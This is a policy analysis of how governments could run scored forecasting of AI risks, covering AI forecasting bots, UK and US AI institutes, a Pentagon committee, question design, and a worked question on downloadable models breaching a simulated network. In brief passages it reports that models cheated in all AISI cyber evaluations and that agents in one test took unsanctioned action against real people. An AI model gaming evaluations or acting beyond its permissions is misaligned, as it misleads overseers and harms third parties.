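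Backtests, in which a system answers questions that have already resolved, are much weaker evidence than tests on questions that are still open. Developers try to keep the outcomes from the system but often fail, because the answer may be in the model's training data or in an article that someone updated later. Several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters came from backtests.

These tests all use mostly traditional, short-term questions. Alexander reports that when the institute tried conditional questions, about what would happen if some other event occurred, the AI systems of late 2025 did significantly worse. Researchers think the systems have improved since then but are still worse than the best human forecasters. A program on AI risk would need many conditional forecasts, because officials want to know what a new rule would do. The systems, like everyone else, have also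 underestimated AI progress.

### What cheap forecasts change for a volunteer program

Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. An AI model can produce a forecast the same day, update it whenever news arrives, and work through a thousand combinations of conditions, which no volunteer would do. ACE's losing teams and the classified market both had too few regular forecasters. An agency with a good model on its secure network would need far fewer people.

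A government program could also quickly measure a system's skill on ordinary questions. Metaculus scored 297 questions for its spring 2026 bot tournament, while RAND's platform and its predecessors scored 298 across all their seasons.

But making more forecasts doesn't produce more outcomes to check them against. Telling a 1% chance from a 3% chance still takes about 400 independent cases, however many people or models forecast them. Adding bots doesn't reliably improve the combined forecast either. In the summer of 2026, the ten best bots together scored −0.26 against the Pros, while all 274 together scored −12.08. The larger group included many weak bots, and since most bots run on a few companies' models, they probably share many mistakes that averaging can't remove.

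People would still have to choose the questions, rule on disputed outcomes and supply information that isn't on the internet, such as what an inspector saw inside a laboratory. They may also forecast better with a machine's help. *From Prediction to Foresight* cites a 2024 experiment in which people using a language model were 23% more accurate. Relying on machines alone would mean using AI companies' products to estimate the danger from such products, so an agency would want several rival models and some human forecasters to compare them with.

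## How the earlier choices apply to government forecasts of AI risk

By late 2026 the British and American governments were testing AI models, writing scenarios and ordering reports on where the technology was heading. None of these efforts seems to publish probabilities that anyone later scores. An agency that wanted such forecasts could draw questions and answers from this work, but it would face most of the choices that the sponsors of PAM, ACE and the ICPM faced.

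### What the two governments already do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closest to forecasting. It has tested advanced models since November 2023 and had covered more than 30 by the end of 2025, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It shared most of its results only inside government and with AI companies until it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of the trends. In 2026 AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trend. But it does not seem to publish probabilities for where these trends will lead.

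No act of Parliament establishes AISI, so a minister could probably close it without a vote in Parliament. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give it statutory powers. Clark, the minister who answered, stressed that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). The following May, the government left an AI bill out of its legislative program (Jones, 2026).

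Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties, which include testing models by agreement with their developers and comparing American systems with foreign ones. Its national security tests are to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. Nobody can demonstrate a risk from a model that doesn't exist yet, so forecasting is at best a marginal part of its work.

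Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the center in law and authorize $20 million a year, according to Roll Call (2026). The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would require the Commerce Department to report to Congress each year on capabilities that AI might plausibly gain in the coming years. That would be close to an official duty to forecast, but nobody could score a claim that AI might "plausibly" gain a capability. The center's legal basis would expire after five years.

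The Defense Department has a more explicit assignment. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, required the department to set up a committee of senior officials by April 1, 2026. Its duties include "analyzing the forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The committee must meet every three months and report by January 31, 2027, and its authority ends in December 2027.

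It is unclear whether the committee has met. The law gives a seat to the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, but he did not mention the committee when he testified to Congress six weeks after the deadline. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) described targeting software, drones and data centers.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from Britain's Government Office for Science, describes five possible futures, from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and systems that don't act as intended pose severe risks. The office chose not to estimate how likely each scenario is, reasoning that calculating probabilities can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. It does make some predictions, such as that AI will "likely" work more autonomously by 2030, but it doesn't give them numerical probabilities.

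Departments across the British government have used an earlier set of these scenarios to test their policies. The ICPM's prices never got that much use. Scenarios are easier to adopt partly because nobody can show that they were wrong, but this also means officials can't use them to learn whose judgment to trust.

The International AI Safety Report reviews scientific evidence and disagreements. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired its interim edition in 2024, and AISI coordinated the work.

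| Effort | What it produces | Who pays | Who uses it | Protection in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Test results and trends | British government | Departments, AI companies, the public | None of its own |
| CAISSI | Assessments of existing models, guidance on testing | US Congress | Federal agencies, AI developers | None found; House committee approved a bill in June 2026 |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | A report, due January 2027 | Defense Department, apparently | Defense leaders, Congress | Until December 31, 2027 |
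| *AI Scenarios 2030* | Scenarios without likelihoods | British government | Policy teams across government | None known |
| International AI Safety Report | Review of evidence | British government, at least for coordination | Governments, including the Government Office for Science | None known |

### Paying forecasters

A government program on AI risk should not let anyone's winnings depend on a disaster. Senators found bets of that kind the easiest part of PAM to attack. An AI version would also have a practical problem, because employees of AI companies could bet on events they control, such as the release of a model.

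An agency that wants information AI companies keep private can negotiate with them for it, as AISI and CAISI already do, instead of paying employees to leak it. This weakens the best argument for a real-money market, which is that it would reward people for revealing that information.

Sponsors still have good reason to pay forecasters for their time, since people who understand AI can earn a lot elsewhere. An arrangement like INFER's in 2022 would probably cost about 4% of CAISSI's 2026 appropriation, although staff to write and resolve the questions would cost more. A sponsor could add prizes for accuracy over many questions, as IARPA did.

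Even without bets, many knowledgeable forecasters have financial interests because they own shares in AI companies or work for them. The program should ask them to disclose these interests.

### Public questions and closed ones

When a program publishes its questions, outsiders can check its record and defend it. The ICPM had few defenders when its money ran out. But publishing some questions about AI would help an attacker, and others depend on evidence that companies won't release. Under the House bill, the center could not publish a company's information without the company's consent, and no government body could use that information to regulate the company. These rules would make companies more willing to cooperate, but they would also let critics say that the industry decides what the public may know.

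The program could run two sets of questions. Anyone could see and answer the questions with public outcomes, while officials and cleared forecasters would answer the dangerous or confidential ones. One team would score both sets by the same rules and publish the overall accuracy for each. The Pentagon committee's report will be divided similarly, since the law requires a public version but allows a classified annex.

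The closed set would have fewer and probably less varied forecasters. AI systems could supply some of the missing forecasts, but only if the agency could run the systems on a secure network.

### Who checks the wording

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030.

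On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this didn't count because both models had already been released. It applied its criteria correctly, but an official who wanted to know whether governments would start restricting powerful models would have cared about the order. She might have caught the problem if someone had shown her the draft question and asked which events she would count as a yes.

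ACE's program manager approved every question, which gave one person control but didn't guarantee useful answers. For a catastrophe question, the program's staff could write the draft, an outside expert could check the technical terms, and the official who will use the forecast could approve it. Someone who has worked for a newspaper or a legislator should then write the most damaging summary of the question that a hostile reader could honestly give. AI companies could correct facts but should have no veto. AI questions become outdated quickly, so the program might give reviewers a week.

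They would also have to be careful with the word "catastrophe". The institute's panel considered two kinds of AI disaster. One would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, and the median expert put its chance by 2050 at 62%. The other would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, and the median expert put its chance by 2050 at 5% if AI advances rapidly and 1% if it advances slowly. A headline that applied the 62% to the larger disaster would greatly overstate its risk.

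Official names can cause confusion too. In a question from an American agency, "a super intelligence incident" could now mean a mistake by an ordinary chatbot. Congress seems to have preferred a plainer name for the Pentagon committee. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025), a bill from Senator Mike Rounds, proposed the committee under that name. The final law calls it the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" but still lists AGI among its subjects. The milder name may have attracted less opposition, but there is no way to tell whether it mattered.

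### Briefing legislators early

An early briefing might have kept Senator Wyden's objections to PAM private, but DARPA's many briefings on Total Information Awareness didn't save that program. Briefings can prevent complaints about secrecy, but they won't persuade people who object to the program itself.

Early briefings give opponents more time to organize. An agency should probably accept that risk, because a senator who objects to a question in private may settle for new wording. It should brief likely critics from both parties and show them the most alarming questions exactly as they will appear.

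Some legislators are already interested in official AI foresight. In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks' office published his letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on the importance of the AI Futures committee (*Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). Banks, an Indiana Republican, was concerned about competition with China. A program that forecast only American companies' accidents might not interest him, but one that also covered Chinese capabilities probably would.

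### Choosing a home

CAISI has technical staff and agreements with AI developers, but it doesn't defend networks or respond to attacks, so other agencies would have to act on its forecasts. It is also supposed to be the industry's main contact in government, which makes it an awkward judge of the industry's risks. An agency that does respond to attacks, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has more use for a forecast but less access to the evidence needed to make one. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, reports that CISA still lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release in 2026.

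The White House's new Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). One of its leaders is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose office once helped run the ICPM. He could be the senior champion that forecasting's supporters have long wanted, at least while he stays in the job.

The most promising arrangement is for CISA to pay for forecasts on cyber risks and choose the subjects, for CAISI or AISI to supply the test results, and for a separate contractor to rule on outcomes and keep the scores. The contractor should be separate because the testers may be involved in the events being forecast. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. If AISI had also been judging a forecast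 on whether an AI agent would do this, it would have had to rule on an incident from its own test.

A law would help, but it wouldn't guarantee that a forecasting program is funded or lasts long enough to resolve its questions. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* recommends that Congress authorize CAISI and another office as "hubs of strategic AI foresight" and protect them from political turnover. But even if a law authorized $20 million a year, Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. A question about 2035 also couldn't be resolved until after both the Pentagon committee and the center's five-year term under the House bill had ended. The program should therefore name in advance an archive to keep every forecast and explanation, and someone to resolve the remaining questions if the program closes.

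### Tying a forecast to a decision

None of the earlier crowd programs seems to have agreed with an official beforehand on what the official would do if a forecast reached a given probability. Such an agreement would limit the staff's questions to risks where a forecast could change a decision. Officials may resist because they don't want a crowd to make their decisions. A known threshold also gives people a reason to push the forecast above or below it. A company that sells security software would want a high forecast, and an AI developer might want a low one.

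A softer version would require the official to act or explain in writing why she hadn't. She would still make the decision, and the program would have a record of whether anyone used its forecasts.

Only the advice on wording is based on direct evidence from AI forecasts. The rest is based mainly on analogies with geopolitical forecasting, some much stronger than others.

| Recommendation | Basis | Support |
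|---|---|---|
| Let no payment depend on one disaster | Strong analogy | PAM's cancellation; IARPA's prizes for overall accuracy drew no similar attack |
| Publish scores, but keep dangerous questions closed | Moderate analogy | The ICPM had little public record to defend it |
| Have the official who will use the answer check the wording | Evidence from AI forecasts | The June 2026 order that didn't count as a restriction |
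| Brief likely critics before launch | Weak analogy | Wyden's complaint, but also the failure of DARPA's many briefings |
| Choose a home that has asked for forecasts | Strong analogy | The ICPM's ending and the Political Instability Task Force's long life |
| Agree on a decision in advance | Mostly reasoning | Interviews about why officials ignored forecasts; no known trial |

### A worked question

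Suppose CISA wants to know when attackers will be able to download a model that can break into a well-defended company network on its own. A developer that releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) can't later withdraw the model or see who is using it. AISI already tests models on simulated networks, so its results could settle the question.

| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| Question | In a test, will an AI model that anyone can download break through AISI's hardest simulated company network by June 30, 2027? |
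| Network | The hardest one on which AISI had published results by December 31, 2026 |
| What counts | The model completes every stage in at least one of ten attempts, without human help or cheating, within a computing budget fixed in advance |
| Resolution source | Results that AISI publishes by the deadline, alone or with CAISSI; void if AISI publishes no such test of a downloadable model |
| Official | The director of CISA |
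| Trigger | The combined forecast stays at 30% or higher for seven days |
| Action | Within two weeks, she orders federal agencies to repair or disconnect their most exposed systems, or explains in writing why not |

The question includes rules on cheating and computing because AISI found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and found that raising the computing limit changed how capable the models appeared. Without those rules, two honest judges could resolve the question differently.

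Forecasters could start from AISI's 2026 finding that recent downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a closed model released in September 2026 could beat the network, then with the same gap a downloadable model could do so between January and April 2027. The gap might be wider on the hardest network, and AISI would need time to test the model and publish the results, so the answer is far from certain.

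The 30% trigger comes from comparing the order's cost with the losses it would prevent. Suppose the order costs $30 million. If the model appears, attacks on unprepared agencies will cost them $200 million on average, and the order would prevent half of that. Acting early then saves money on average if the chance of the model appearing is above 30%, since 30% of $100 million is $30 million. At 45%, the order saves an average of $15 million. Forecast errors near the threshold cost little, so if the true chance is 32% and the forecast is 28%, waiting costs an average of $2 million.

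These figures are invented, and CISA would find the real ones hard to estimate. The forecast would be scored for accuracy, but the $200 million figure might never be checked in a similar way.

Unlike a forecast of an actual attack, a forecast on this question can still be scored fairly after CISA acts on it, because repairing government networks doesn't change whether a model can beat AISI's simulation. The disadvantage is that a model might beat the simulation without anyone using it in an attack, or attackers might succeed with a weaker model.

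### How a public page could go wrong

Suppose the crowd's forecast is 41%. To save space, a web designer shortens the title to "Will AI break through company network by June 30?", leaving out that the forecast is about a simulation, and puts "41%" beside it. A reporter could then write that the government sees a 41% chance of AI hacking into a company by summer.

Publishing the trigger could cause even more trouble. If the page shows that CISA acts at 30%, a senator could say that the agency accepts a 29% chance of a devastating attack to save $30 million. Trade-offs like this between safety and money made people angry in Tetlock's experiments.

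CISA could reduce the danger by keeping the words "in a test" in every version of the title and by listing the steps it already takes to protect networks regardless of the forecast probability. It could leave the cost estimate off the page but give it to the oversight committees before launch, so nobody could fairly accuse the agency of hiding it.

Conditional forecasts are just as easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50% chance that the smaller kind of disaster would happen by 2035, assuming it happens by 2050. Since they put its chance of happening by 2050 at 62%, their overall chance for 2035 is roughly 31%. A reader who missed the condition would overstate the risk by more than half.

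### The likely political attacks

Opponents of a government program on AI risk could call it alarmist. In a speech on AI that Air University reported, Hegseth promised a "wartime approach" to "people and policies that block this progress". His examples were slow contracting, testing and data sharing, not forecasting. Still, a Pentagon official who published a high probability of disaster might reasonably worry about being seen as one of those people.

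Official probabilities would also easily make headlines. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security professionals, including current and former officials and outside experts. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026), an article about the survey, led with the risk of losing control of AI. If a private institute's survey gets that headline, an agency's forecast would probably get a larger one.

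The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes AISI's report as a way to "cut through hype and misinformation". This is easier with test results than with forecasts, because the events being forecast haven't happened yet. A forecasting program could show that it isn't looking only for bad news by also asking about AI's benefits, as the Forecasting Research Institute planned to do in its next survey.

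Critics could also accuse the program of serving the AI industry. According to Cybersecurity Dive, experts in the 2026 survey worried that the US government's reliance on industry expertise could lead to regulatory capture, in which companies steer the officials meant to oversee them. The survey also found that the government couldn't verify what the leading AI companies told it. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety standards.

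Some critics making this accusation would suspect companies of hiding dangers, and others would suspect them of exaggerating their products' power. A forecasting program could test both suspicions by scoring industry employees' forecasts separately. If these were consistently too low or too high, the program could give them less weight and publish the reason.

The charge of complacency would come after a disaster or a surprise. In the days after the Mythos release, according to the Institute for Progress, the White House hurriedly formed a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. The institute wants the government to get better at anticipating such moments. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's AI agenda, also considers the government "dangerously behind on AI". Both groups say they want "readiness",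 and a forecasting program might win more support in Washington if it were described that way rather than in terms of "risk".

A 20% forecast will look alarmist if no attack happens and complacent if one does. A long record of well-calibrated forecasts would be a fair defense, but few people would want to hear it right after an attack. The director of CISA would be in a better position if she could also show what she did after receiving the forecast.
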